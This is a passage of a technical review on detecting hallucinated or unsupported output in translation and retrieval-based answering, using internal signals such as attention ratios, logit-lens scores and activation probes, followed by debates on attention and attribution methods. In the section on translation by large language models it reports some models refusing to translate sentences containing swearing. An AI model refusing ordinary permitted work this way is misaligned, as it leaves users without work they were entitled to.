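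Most external detectors did much worse when there was little training data for a language. For hallucinations and omissions together, XNLI fell from 0.79 in the well-resourced directions to 0.52 in the poorly resourced ones, and LaBSE fell from 0.83 to 0.67. Source share started lower but was more stable, at 0.62 and 0.67 respectively.

Dale and colleagues conclude that internal methods do better for such languages. An exception in their results is BLASER-QE, an external model trained to predict similarity of meaning across many languages, which scored 0.85 and 0.79. An external detector can therefore work for poorly resourced languages if its training covers them well enough.

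HalOmi also shows why tests on artificial errors can mislead. Dale and colleagues made the model hallucinate more by reducing its attention to the source to 30% of normal strength. On these translations, source share scored 0.83 and log-probability 0.72, the reverse of their order on natural errors. The change weakened the connection that source share measures, so it probably made the errors unusually easy to detect with that method.

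Source share did better at finding individual wrong words. It beat log-probability for both added and omitted words, and combining the two measures worked better still. This fits the idea that averaging over a whole sentence hides short hallucinations. All of these results come from one translation model, and the researchers didn't test whether they apply to others.

### Translation by large language models

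People now often use general language models for translation, and these models make different mistakes from older translation systems. Vasileva and Sim, who work for the translation company Language Weaver, found few of the endless repetitions that older systems produced. Some models refused to translate a sentence because it contained swearing, or added remarks such as "Certainly!" before the translation. The hardest errors to find were fluent additions of only a few words. In one case, the Dutch translation of a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named North Korea, which may be correct but isn't in the source.

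LaBSE was the best overall detector of hallucinations in the 2022 study, but Vasileva and Sim found it inadequate for additions this small. They tried two other external methods on 197 translations from English into Italian, 22 of which contained such additions. A quality model they had trained further on artificial additions found only four of the 22, but raised no false alarms. A program that looked for two or more consecutive words with no counterpart in the source found 17, but also flagged 59 translations the annotators hadn't marked.

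Some extra words improve a translation. One model translated "NSW" as "New South Wales" and "Al's was around the corner" as "Al's shop was around the corner", which helps Italian readers who might not understand the original. A program that only looks for translated words without a counterpart in the source can't distinguish a useful explanation from an invention. But only three of the 59 false alarms were strictly explanations like these, and many of the others came from mistakes in matching the words.

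Other researchers also rely on external checks for these models. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) trained a translation model to hallucinate less and reported a 96% reduction, measured with BLASER-QE. The researchers had also used BLASER-QE to help select the training data, so they repeated the evaluation with a program that counts repeated phrases. By that measure, the average rate over five languages fell from 0.81% to 0.06%. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) gives a judge model separate instructions for finding untranslated text and unnecessary repetition. These checks work for obvious failures, but they wouldn't catch the added mention of North Korea.

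The earlier ranking of detectors may therefore not hold for large language models. LaBSE's failure on small additions is a reason not to rely on it, but Vasileva and Sim didn't measure source share, so their results don't show that source share would do better. Source share averaged over the whole sentence would probably miss one added name. A score for each word might miss it too, because the source's mention of a nuclear and missile programme may have led the model to name North Korea. The source would then have strongly influenced the name without supporting it.

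## Can a model's internal signals reveal answers that depart from the supplied documents?

In translation, a low source share revealed output unrelated to the source but missed small additions. These are the usual problem when a model answers from retrieved documents. Most of an answer may follow the documents while one name or figure comes from memory.

Detectors for answers that depart from the supplied documents use three kinds of signal from inside a model. Some compare the model's attention to the documents with its attention to its own recent words. Others calculate separate scores for the use of the documents and the use of memory. The rest are probes, which are small classifiers that read a property of the answer from the model's activations.

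### Attention to the documents

Lookback Lens, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only attention weights. Whenever a model generates a token, each attention head divides its attention between the tokens of the context and those the model has just written. For each head, Lookback Lens calculates

lookback ratio = C / (C + N),

where C is the average weight on a context token and N is the average weight on a newly written token.

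Suppose the budget memo is 20 tokens long and the model has written five tokens of its summary. One head gives 0.9 of its attention to the memo and 0.1 to the summary, so C is 0.045, N is 0.020 and the ratio is 0.69. Another head gives 0.6 to the memo and 0.4 to the summary, so C is 0.030, N is 0.080 and the ratio is 0.27. The second ratio is low even though most of that head's attention goes to the memo, because the summary is so short that each of its tokens gets more attention on average than each memo token.

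A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 such ratios for each token. Lookback Lens averages each ratio over a stretch of text and gives the averages to a linear classifier, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each head. The classifier outputs the probability that the context supports that stretch.

A large attention weight can carry little information, so the method works only if some heads' ratios differ in practice between supported and unsupported text, which they seem to do. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) tested Lookback Lens with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The method's AUROC was 0.875 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and 0.944 on their own dataset, RAGognize. For each test, they trained the classifier on other examples from the same dataset, so these results don't show how well it would work on unfamiliar material.

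### Reading a prediction layer by layer

Several other detectors rely on the logit lens, a technique the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. After its last layer, a model converts its activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

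In this invented example, a model with 32 layers is about to write the new day in its summary of the memo.

| After layer | Probability of "Tuesday" | Probability of "Thursday" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Halfway through, the likelier word is "Tuesday", which the memo mentions first. The later layers change the prediction to "Thursday".

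Training doesn't prepare the earlier layers for this conversion, so the readings are approximate. A variant called the tuned lens adds a correction for each layer. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used both techniques to predict whether answers were correct, and the correction made almost no difference. For Llama 3 8B, the classifier was right 78.2% of the time with the logit lens and 77.9% with the tuned lens.

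### Weighing the documents against memory

ReDeEP (2024) calculates two scores for each generated token. For the context score, it finds the document tokens that certain attention heads attend to most and measures how similar their representations are to that of the generated token. For the memory score, it uses the logit lens to measure how much the predicted probabilities change from just before to just after a feed-forward network, the part of each layer where models appear to store much of their factual knowledge. A low context score and a high memory score suggest that the answer departs from the documents.

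Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, point out that users of ReDeEP have to choose which heads and layers to count, and that the best choice varies with the model and the dataset. Their own method, also called LUMINA, avoids this choice. To get its context score, it runs the answer through the model twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with documents that belong to another question. It then compares the two sets of next-token probabilities:

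context score = sum over all pairs of tokens u and v of d(u) × d(v) × k(u, v).

Here d(u) is the difference between token u's probabilities in the two runs, and k(u, v) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the representations of tokens u and v. This distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy and, unlike the KL divergence in PECoRe, it is smaller when probability moves between similar words.

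Suppose the memo raises the probability of "Thursday" by 0.7 and lowers that of "Friday" by 0.7. If the two words have a similarity of 0.9, the score is 2 × 0.49 × (1 − 0.9), or about 0.10. If the memo had instead lowered the probability of "postponed", which has a similarity of 0.5 to "Thursday", the score would be 0.49. Giving less weight to shifts between similar words makes sense for synonyms, but it could understate the memo's influence on the details that matter, such as which day a meeting is on.

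LUMINA's memory score measures how late the model settles on its prediction. It takes the token that is most likely after the last layer and uses the logit lens to follow that token's probability through the earlier ones:

memory score = [sum over layers of l × (1 − p_l / p_final)] / [sum over layers of l / H_l].

Here, l is the layer's number, p_l is the token's probability after that layer, and p_final is its final probability. If p_l is higher than p_final, the ratio counts as 1. H_l is the entropy of the layer's prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The sums leave out the last layer.

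Suppose a model has four layers, a final probability of 0.80, and first three readings of 0.08, 0.60 and 0.80. The top of the fraction is then 0.9 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.4. If the readings are instead 0, 0.08 and 0.20, the top is 1 + 1.8 + 2.25 = 5.05. If the bottom is 3 in both cases, the scores are 0.47 and 1.68. LUMINA treats the higher score as a sign of greater use of memory because the layers were still adding information late. To rate an answer, it subtracts the context score from the memory score, with equal weights, and averages the result over all tokens.

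Late settling might also mean that the model had to work something out from the documents. To check their interpretation, Yeh and colleagues tested four predictions. For example, the memory score should be higher when a model answers without documents, and the context score should be higher for summaries than for answers to questions. All four predictions held for all four models. But each test compared averages over more than 65,000 tokens, so the results could have been clear even if the groups overlapped heavily. The scores seem to move in the right direction on average, but the tests don't show that they are accurate for a single answer.

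The next table gives AUROCs for detecting unsupported answers. People labelled the answers in RAGTruth. GPT-4o labelled those in HalluRAG, and people verified the labels. The entropy method measures only how uncertain the model's predictions were. RefChecker uses language models to split each answer into claims and compare the claims with the documents.

| Dataset and model | LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy | RefChecker |
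|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.696 | 0.587 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.768 | 0.636 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 3 8B | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 0.572 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral 7B | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.602 |
| HalluRAG, Llama 2 7B | 0.915 | 0.677 | 0.910 | 0.491 |
| HalluRAG, Llama 2 13B | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.783 | 0.567 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral 7B | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.919 | 0.507 |

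LUMINA beat ReDeEP in six of the seven tests. The largest gains were on HalluRAG, but the published precision and recall figures imply that each of those tests had only about 80 answers, of which 10 to 20 were unsupported. The 0.990 for Mistral therefore depends on about ten unsupported answers. On the larger RAGTruth, LUMINA's lead over ReDeEP was at most 5 points.

Plain entropy also did surprisingly well, although it doesn't compare the answer with any document. A model is often uncertain when it invents something, so these detectors may partly be detecting uncertainty. Still, entropy was less consistent, and it scored 9 points below LUMINA on RAGTruth for Llama 2 13B.

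Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the causes of 100 errors. It attributed 64% of the 50 unsupported answers that LUMINA had missed to low scores on summaries, where one contradiction sits among many supported statements. Averaging caused the same weakness in translation. Of the 50 false alarms, GPT-5 attributed 32% to wrong labels and 24% to poor documents. An appropriate reply that the documents don't contain the answer will also get a low context score.

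### Probes for the source of an answer

A simple probe calculates

probability = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations for one token, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The labels determine what this probability means. Take the document that places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town. If a model answers "Paris" from memory, a probe for the source of the answer should indicate memory, a probe for correctness should pass the answer, and a probe for support should flag it.

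Tighidet, Mei and colleagues, in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, trained probes for the source. They used prompts that contradicted what the model had learned, so its answer showed which source it had followed. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that such a probe may learn to recognise how a model resolves a contradiction, which most real questions don't involve. They therefore built a training set in which only one source was available at a time:

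1. They picked a name from a Wikipedia passage and used three prompts to test whether the model could produce it without the passage.
2. If the model could, they removed every mention of the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it.
3. If it couldn't, they left the name in and removed a different one, so the model had to take the name from the passage.
4. They had the model complete a sentence that called for the name, and recorded its activations.

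They did this for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A linear probe that combined all the layers reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 using activations from the first token the model generated, and 0.94 to 0.96 using those from the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording alone was enough to predict some of the labels but far from all.

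A simpler possible explanation for the high scores is that the probes learned to check whether the passage contained the name. In the training set, the name was in the passage whenever the model had to read it, and absent whenever the model had to remember it. Brink and colleagues tested this with questions the model could answer from memory, each paired with an unrelated passage that happened to contain the answer. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.541, close to guessing. The linear probe had evidently learned something beyond matching names, but matching names still caused some of its errors.

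With unrelated passages in general, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory, so it doesn't simply respond to the presence of a passage. When both memory and the passage were sufficient, it attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Nobody can check the 87.1% figure, because either source would have produced the same answer. Yet readers most need the probe in this case, since comparing the answer with the passage can't show which source the model used.

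Errors were more common when the probe indicated that the model was using the wrong source. Wrong answers were up to about 70% more common when a question needed memory and the probe pointed to an irrelevant passage, and about 30% more common when a question needed the passage and the probe pointed to memory. Many answers were also wrong when the probe indicated the right source. A model can use the right source and still misread it, for example by swapping the two days in the memo.

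### Probes for correctness

Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was true. They asked six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters factual questions from the TriviaQA and MMLU datasets. They report about 75% accuracy using the activations at the first output token, before the model has written the rest of its answer.

On TriviaQA, these classifiers were 74.3% accurate on average, with a range of 67.9% to 78.5%. Always predicting the more common outcome, whether that was a right or a wrong answer, would have been 63.0% accurate on average. For Llama 3 8B, the classifier improved on that baseline only from 69.9% to 75.9%, and asking the model how confident it was in its answer did better, at 78.9%. For most of the other models, asking was clearly less accurate than reading the activations.

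The models received no documents in this experiment, so the result doesn't show whether an answer follows a document. It does show that the meaning of an internal score can depend on the task. Liu and colleagues included ReDeEP's memory score among their signals and expected it to be high for correct answers, since a model that draws heavily on memory probably knows the subject. ReDeEP treats a high score as a warning because the answers it checks should come from the documents. Both readings are reasonable for their tasks. On TriviaQA, the memory score alone gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77, but on MMLU's multiple-choice questions it was barely better than guessing.

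In a separate test that did supply documents, Liu and colleagues paired each TriviaQA question with its original document and with a version in which a language model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. After rescaling, they subtracted ReDeEP's memory score from its context score. The result was higher for the correct document in 79.2% of cases, averaged over four models. The models' stated confidence was higher for the correct document in only about 20% of cases, probably because they often gave both documents the same rating and ties counted as failures. The internal score may have reflected familiarity rather than truth, because the correct document was also more likely to match what the model had learned.

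### Probes for support

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) is among the earliest work on probes for unsupported statements. It covered three tasks in which the output should follow a given text. The probes detected errors like those they had been trained on but did poorly on other tasks, and probes trained on artificial errors were poor at detecting natural ones.

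Ridder and colleagues therefore collected natural errors. They took Wikipedia facts whose sources were dated after 23 May 2024, too late for any of their four answering models to have learned them. The supplied passages contained the answer to about half of the questions and only similar material for the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported tokens in 18,492 answers. Since the models couldn't have memorized the facts, any specific answer that the passages didn't support had to be invented or guessed.

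Their detector, RAGognizer, is a small network attached to the middle layer of a language model. It gives each new token a probability of being unsupported. Ordinary probes leave the language model unchanged, but Ridder and colleagues trained both together to minimise

total loss = error in predicting the next token + error in detecting unsupported tokens.

This training changes the activations so that unsupported tokens become easier to recognise. In Llama 2 7B, the AUROC for separating them from other tokens rose from 0.789 to 0.896. RAGognizer therefore partly creates the signal it measures. The training also reduced the share of Llama's answers with unsupported content from 57.0% to 13.3%, while ordinary training on good answers reduced it only to 43.8%. For the newer Qwen3-4B, RAGognizer's training reduced the share from 5.6% to 3.6%.

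RAGognizer rates a whole answer by the highest score of any token, so a single invented name can be enough to flag a long answer. LUMINA's average can miss such an error.

Ridder and colleagues also tested RAGognizer on the knowledge conflicts that Xie and colleagues had created with ChatGPT. Its AUROC was 0.961 when the passage agreed with the model's memory, 0.938 when the passage contradicted that memory, and 0.693 when there was no passage. MiniCheck-7B, a checker that reads only text, scored 0.981, 0.954 and 0.685 in the same three conditions. Both detectors had learned to judge answers against a passage, and without one they could only be judging whether the answer was true. A probe that other researchers had trained to detect factual errors did slightly better without a passage, at 0.723.

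### How probes compare with checkers that read only the text

This table gives Ridder and colleagues' AUROCs for whole answers. An asterisk means the detector's training or calibration data came from the same dataset as the test.

| Detector | What it reads | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | Activations of Qwen3-4B | 0.874 | 0.949* | 0.904 | 0.727 |
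| Lookback Lens | Attention of Qwen3-4B | 0.875* | 0.944* | – | – |
| HallucinationProbes | Activations of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.781 | 0.833 | 0.949 | 0.763 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Text | 0.631 | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.717 |
| HDM-2-3B | Text | 0.880* | 0.754 | 0.839 | 0.696* |
| LettuceDetect-L | Text | 0.919* | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.609 |

RAGognizer has the highest average over the four datasets, but one of them, RAGognize, is its own. On the other three it averages 0.835, almost the same as HallucinationProbes at 0.831 and well above MiniCheck at 0.721. LettuceDetect, which reads only text, has the best result on RAGTruth, the dataset it was trained on, and one of the worst on RAGognize. A detector's results seem to depend about as much on whether its training data resemble the test data as on whether it reads activations or text.

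All the text-based checkers in the table are small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The results suggest that a small model's activations can be more useful than a small checker's output, but they don't show that probes beat a large model that reads both texts carefully. On the knowledge conflicts overall, even MiniCheck scored slightly higher than RAGognizer, at 0.917 to 0.893.

Other comparisons used weaker baselines. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) trained five probes on Llama 2 7B's answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. The best reached an AUROC of 0.858 on 5,000 test answers, and a simple probe that averaged all the activations reached 0.744. The text-based baselines measured only how similar an answer was to a reference answer. They scored 0.41 to 0.42, worse than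 the 0.5 expected from random ranking, so they were a poor test of what text-based checking can do.

Speed is a better reason to use probes. Salehmohamed and colleagues' probes added 1 to 7 milliseconds to answers that took 4.3 seconds to generate. A probe can also score each token as the model produces it, while a text-based checker usually needs at least a complete claim. A system with a probe could therefore stop or search for more documents before finishing a faulty sentence.

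### Labels from other checkers

Most of these detectors learned from labels that somebody, or another program, made by comparing finished text with its input.

| Detector | What it predicts | Where its training labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Brink and colleagues' probe | Source: passage or memory | The way the examples were constructed |
| Liu and colleagues' classifiers | Correctness | Comparison with known answers, by GPT-4o on TriviaQA |
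| RAGognizer | Support | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Salehmohamed and colleagues' probes | Support | Mistral 7B as a judge |

A probe that reproduced its labels perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Suppose the labelling model accepts the added detail "in Room 4" because it is plausible. The probe then learns to accept such additions, and a test labelled by the same model counts this as correct. Salehmohamed and colleagues trained and tested their probes on labels from Mistral 7B, so their AUROC of 0.858 measures agreement with a small model from 2023. They acknowledge that its judgements may be biased.

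The evidence for RAGognizer is better. One person checked 100 of Gemini's labels and found close agreement, with an F1 of 95.4%. More importantly, RAGognizer did well on RAGTruth, a dataset that was labelled by people and supplied none of its training data. What it learned from Gemini's labels therefore carried over to human ones. Those human labels are uncertain too, because a second annotation of some RAGTruth examples found ten times as many errors.

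LUMINA calculates its scores without labels, so they don't depend on anyone's standard in this way. But a user still has to set the score above which an answer gets a warning, and needs labelled answers to set it sensibly.

### When the generating model is closed

Users who can't read a commercial model's activations can give its answer and the documents to a second, open model and read that model's activations instead. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) calls the second model an observer and uses a linear probe on its activations.

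In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to detect unsupported answers by GPT-4.1-mini to questions about companies' financial reports. For each sentence of an answer, they calculated ReDeEP's context score for all 448 of Qwen3-0.6B's attention heads and ReDeEP's memory score for all 28 of its layers. They dropped scores that largely duplicated others, trained a classifier on Qwen3-0.6B's own answers, and then applied it to GPT-4.1-mini's. They counted an answer as unsupported if the classifier flagged any of its sentences.

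| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect, with Qwen3-0.6B | 62.9% | 94.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, asked directly | 78.8% | 31.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 94.3% | 39.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 91.7% | 66.3% | 76.9% |
| RAGAS, with GPT-4.1 | 75.3% | 77.1% | 76.2% |

Qwen3-0.6B's internal signals were far more useful than its stated verdicts, and they brought InterpDetect's F1 close to GPT-5's. The recall figures imply that the test had only 83 unsupported answers, so the F1 differences among the top three are too small to matter. But more than a third of InterpDetect's warnings were false alarms, compared with about one in twelve of GPT-5's. The calculation also took 42 seconds per example, even with such a small model.

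The labels also favoured InterpDetect. LettuceDetect produced them, and Tan and colleagues kept an answer only if at least one of two language models gave it the same label. InterpDetect was trained on labels made this way, while GPT-5 was given only a short instruction to judge whether the context supported the answer. Some of GPT-5's apparent misses may reflect a looser standard or errors by LettuceDetect. LettuceDetect was itself trained on RAGTruth, so InterpDetect's standard for support comes from RAGTruth's annotators, with LettuceDetect's errors added.

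Yeh and colleagues found that LUMINA also works with the activations of a model that didn't write the answer. On answers by Llama 3 8B, its AUROC was at least as high with Llama 2 7B's activations as with Llama 3 8B's own. In Ridder and colleagues' comparison with text-based checkers, RAGognizer and Lookback Lens likewise used the internal signals of Qwen3-4B to check answers in RAGTruth and RAGognize that other models had written.

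This works because an observer processes the documents before the answer and makes its own prediction of each next token. The documents help it predict an answer that follows them, but a memo doesn't help it predict a room number that isn't in the memo, whichever model wrote the answer. The observer's activations therefore contain information about how well the answer fits the documents.

An observer's activations contain no information about how the first model arrived at its answer. Two of the models that summarised the budget memo wrote the same sentence, but only one took the day from the memo. An observer receives the same memo and sentence in both cases, so its activations are identical, and even a larger observer or a better probe would give both cases the same score.

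An observer's training can also affect the result, since it may predict a statement easily because it has already learned the same fact. Reading an observer's activations is thus a form of post-hoc verification and, like any other checker, can't distinguish a lucky guess from an answer based on the document. To find out whether a closed model used the memo, someone would have to change the day in the memo and run that model again.

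## Do internal signals show what the model used, or only what accompanied its answer?

The activations of a model that only reads an answer can help detect whether the answer is unsupported. A signal can therefore be useful for detection without being part of the process that produced the answer. This may also be true of signals from the model that wrote the answer, because a probe trained on its activations may detect something that tends to occur alongside errors.

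### Prediction, readability and reliance

Researchers make three claims about internal signals, and each needs its own evidence: that a signal predicts errors, that a probe can read information from the activations, and that the model relies on that information when it writes.

Suppose a probe flags most of a model's bad summaries of office memos, including summaries of memos that weren't in the probe's training data. The probe predicts errors, but if most of the bad summaries come from memos laid out as tables, it may only have learned to recognise tables. A rule that flagged every memo laid out as a table would then do about as well. A fair test therefore compares the probe with simple rules like this one, preferably on memos from another office.

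*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labels a question "known" if all of a model's sampled answers are correct and "unknown" if all of them are wrong. It reports that linear probes can accurately distinguish the two from the model's activations. This is a claim about what can be read from the activations, and supporting it requires a probe that works on new cases, with controls to show that the probe isn't detecting something else.

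A model relies on a piece of information if changing that information, and nothing else, would change the output. Even an accurate probe can't establish this. For example, a model's activations probably reveal whether a memo was typed in capitals, but its summary of the memo may be the same either way. To test reliance, researchers have to change the part of the activations that carries the information, leave the rest alone and see whether the output changes.

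### The dispute over attention

Many researchers had presented the words with the largest attention weights as the words responsible for a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this mainly on LSTMs (an older type of network that processes text word by word) with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

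Jain and Wallace found that attention weights didn't consistently agree with gradients, and that changing the weights didn't consistently change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between an LSTM's attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. It was about 0.65 for a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words before applying attention. In one negative review, the LSTM's attention was concentrated on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that concentrated on "was" and left the prediction unchanged, and argued that the two words couldn't both be responsible for the prediction.

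Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". They objected that Jain and Wallace had disconnected the attention weights from the parts of the model that compute them, then altered the weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that any trained model would attend to "was". They also tested giving every word equal attention weight. On a news-topic task, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention hardly mattered there and changing it proves little.

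Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to make the same predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. They only partly succeeded, because the new weights were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace. To test whether the weights were informative, they gave each set to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model's F1 was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the deliberately different ones, so the original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. On medical records about anaemia, however, the deliberately different weights worked as well as the original ones.

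These models only had to sort texts into two classes, which may have made different attention weights easy to find. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same kind of training to question answering and entailment, where the training failed to produce different weights.

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned the use of attention to find out which input words mattered, since gradients and similar methods were designed for that purpose. An attention weight applies at one point in the computation, to a representation that may already contain information from other words, whereas a gradient covers the whole path from the input word to the output. They also cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to give certain words little attention even though the predictions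 demonstrably depended on them.

That argument seems right for tracing a prediction to its input words, and it applies more strongly to current models, which mix information between words in every layer. Attention could still be useful as a warning, but *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows how uninformative it can be. When a model was told not to use a word but was under strong pressure to use it, attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 if the model used it and 0.012 if it didn't. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over all heads, so they could hide differences that a classifier with a separate input for each head, such as Lookback Lens, might find.

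### Testing an attribution method without a known answer

Different gradient methods disagree, so gradients can't tell us for certain what the model used. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common attribution methods to the same prediction about a film review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. Nobody knows the correct scores, and asking people which words look relevant only measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

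Bastings and colleagues therefore created cases in which they knew the answer, by planting a shortcut:

1. They invented marker tokens that didn't occur in the data, and a rule that linked the markers to a label. In one version, the label depended on which of two markers came first.
2. They added texts containing the markers to the training data and labelled them according to the rule.
3. They trained one model on this mixture and another on the original data.
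4. They tested both models on texts that all contained markers and were labelled by the rule.
5. They checked whether each attribution method ranked the markers above all other words.

The models trained on the mixture were at least 99.7% accurate in step 4, while the other models were right 50% of the time, which is chance. The markers must therefore have determined the first group's predictions. Some of the most popular versions of the attribution methods still did poorly at finding the markers. Details such as whether the gradient is computed from the final probability or from the score before it could significantly affect the results.

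A method that passes this test may still fail on ordinary text. A marker that determines the label by itself has much more influence than most words in a real document, where many words may each contribute a little. The test also uses a specially trained classifier, and a method that works on it may not work on a language model that writes summaries.

Researchers can also use deletion tests, which don't require a planted shortcut. They remove the highest-ranked words, or keep only those, and check how the prediction changes. But deletion produces unnatural text. Without "Thursday", the budget memo reads that the meeting "will take place on instead". A model might write a different summary because the sentence is broken, not because it had used the day. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether such tests measure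 the model's reliance on the deleted words or the effect of unnatural text, and proposes changes that keep the input natural. In the memo, that could mean replacing "Thursday" with "Friday".

A different drawback of replacing words with a blank token, according to *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024), is that it favours methods that highlight words whose meaning is far from that of the blank. Researchers can also get the model used to incomplete text, as *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) does by adding a copy of every training text with most of its words replaced at random. But the test then applies to the retrained model, which may rely on different words from the model people use. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds that making the altered texts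 familiar to the model doesn't by itself show that the test measures the right thing.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion tests also assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This assumption fails when the input repeats a fact, as the memo and the calendar did, so a deletion test can wrongly count against a method that highlights one of the copies.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every attribution method to fail some test of this kind, because any explanation simplifies the computation it describes. They would rather know how far a method can be trusted for a particular model, task or type of input. That is more useful than a general verdict on gradients, but it means that a method's success on film reviews is only weak evidence that it can be trusted on answers from retrieved documents.

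### The same false claim with high or low authority

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether models rely on how authoritative a claim in the input sounds. One of their prompts reads "The grass is definitely purple," and another reads "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." Both then ask what colour the grass is, and the researchers recorded which of twelve colours the model gave the highest probability. Since the false claim is the same, any difference between the answers comes from its presentation.

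The researchers first looked for authority in the activations. They used prompts in which the claim was true, so the input and the model's memory agreed. For each layer, they calculated

authority direction = (average activations, high authority) − (average activations, low authority),

using the activations at the end of the prompt. Because these prompts contained no conflict, the direction couldn't simply encode which source the model was about to follow.

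In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times this direction to the activations at one layer raised the rate of false answers to low-authority prompts from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the direction lowered the rate for high-authority prompts from 90% to 6%. These results show that the direction can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses it, because changes this large may put the model in a state it never reaches on its own.

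To test that, Shih and colleagues exchanged values that had occurred naturally. Let h be the activations and s the authority direction rescaled to a length of 1. The authority value is z = s · h, which measures how far the activations lie along the direction. For a low-authority prompt, the exchange is

new h(low) = h(low) + [z(high) − z(low)] × s.

If z is 5 for the high-authority prompt and 1 for the low-authority one, the exchange adds 4 along the authority direction for the low-authority prompt and subtracts 4 for the high-authority prompt. It leaves the rest of that layer's activations unchanged. The researchers made the exchange at eight layers, one at a time, and let the model recompute the later layers after each change.

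They measured the result as

gap closure = (rise in false answers, low authority + fall in false answers, high authority) / (original gap).

Suppose a model gives the false answer to 90% of high-authority prompts and 10% of low-authority ones, a gap of 80 points. If the exchange changes these rates to 63% and 37%, the gap shrinks to 26 points, a closure of about 68%. Closure would be 100% if the two rates became equal and 200% if they swapped completely. A closure of 68% therefore means that each rate moved about a third of the way towards the other's original value.

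| Model | Gap closed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 61–75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 48–64% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 25–37% |

Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect. A stricter comparison used directions that resembled the ordinary variation in each model's activations. In Qwen, the authority direction had about seven times the effect of the strongest of these controls. In Llama, it had 2.9 times the effect of one kind of control but only 1.2 times the effect of another. In OLMo, it had 2.2 times the effect of the first kind and only slightly more effect than the second. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Qwen relies on this direction when it answers questions about colours, and weaker evidence that Llama and OLMo do.

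Even a successful intervention may not have changed what the researchers think it changed. In Qwen, also swapping values along a second direction roughly doubled the effect. But when the researchers shuffled the authority labels and repeated the procedure, the resulting pairs of directions did at least as well in all 99 trials. The second direction therefore affected which source the model followed, but it wasn't specific to authority.

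### Readable but hardly used

Shih and colleagues also tested Qwen on facts about states and countries. They learned an authority direction from one set of facts and applied it to the other. The direction separated high-authority from low-authority prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. They then swapped the authority values at each of the 28 layers, one layer at a time. The largest resulting shift in behaviour was 0.038, whereas rewording the prompt shifted behaviour by 0.454 for countries and 0.492 for states.

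One could nearly always tell from these activations whether the prompt presented its claim as certain or as a rumour, but changing the value that indicates this would hardly affect the answer. A probe can be highly accurate even when the model barely relies on the copy of the information that the probe reads, because the model's choice may depend on something else, such as another direction or several layers together.

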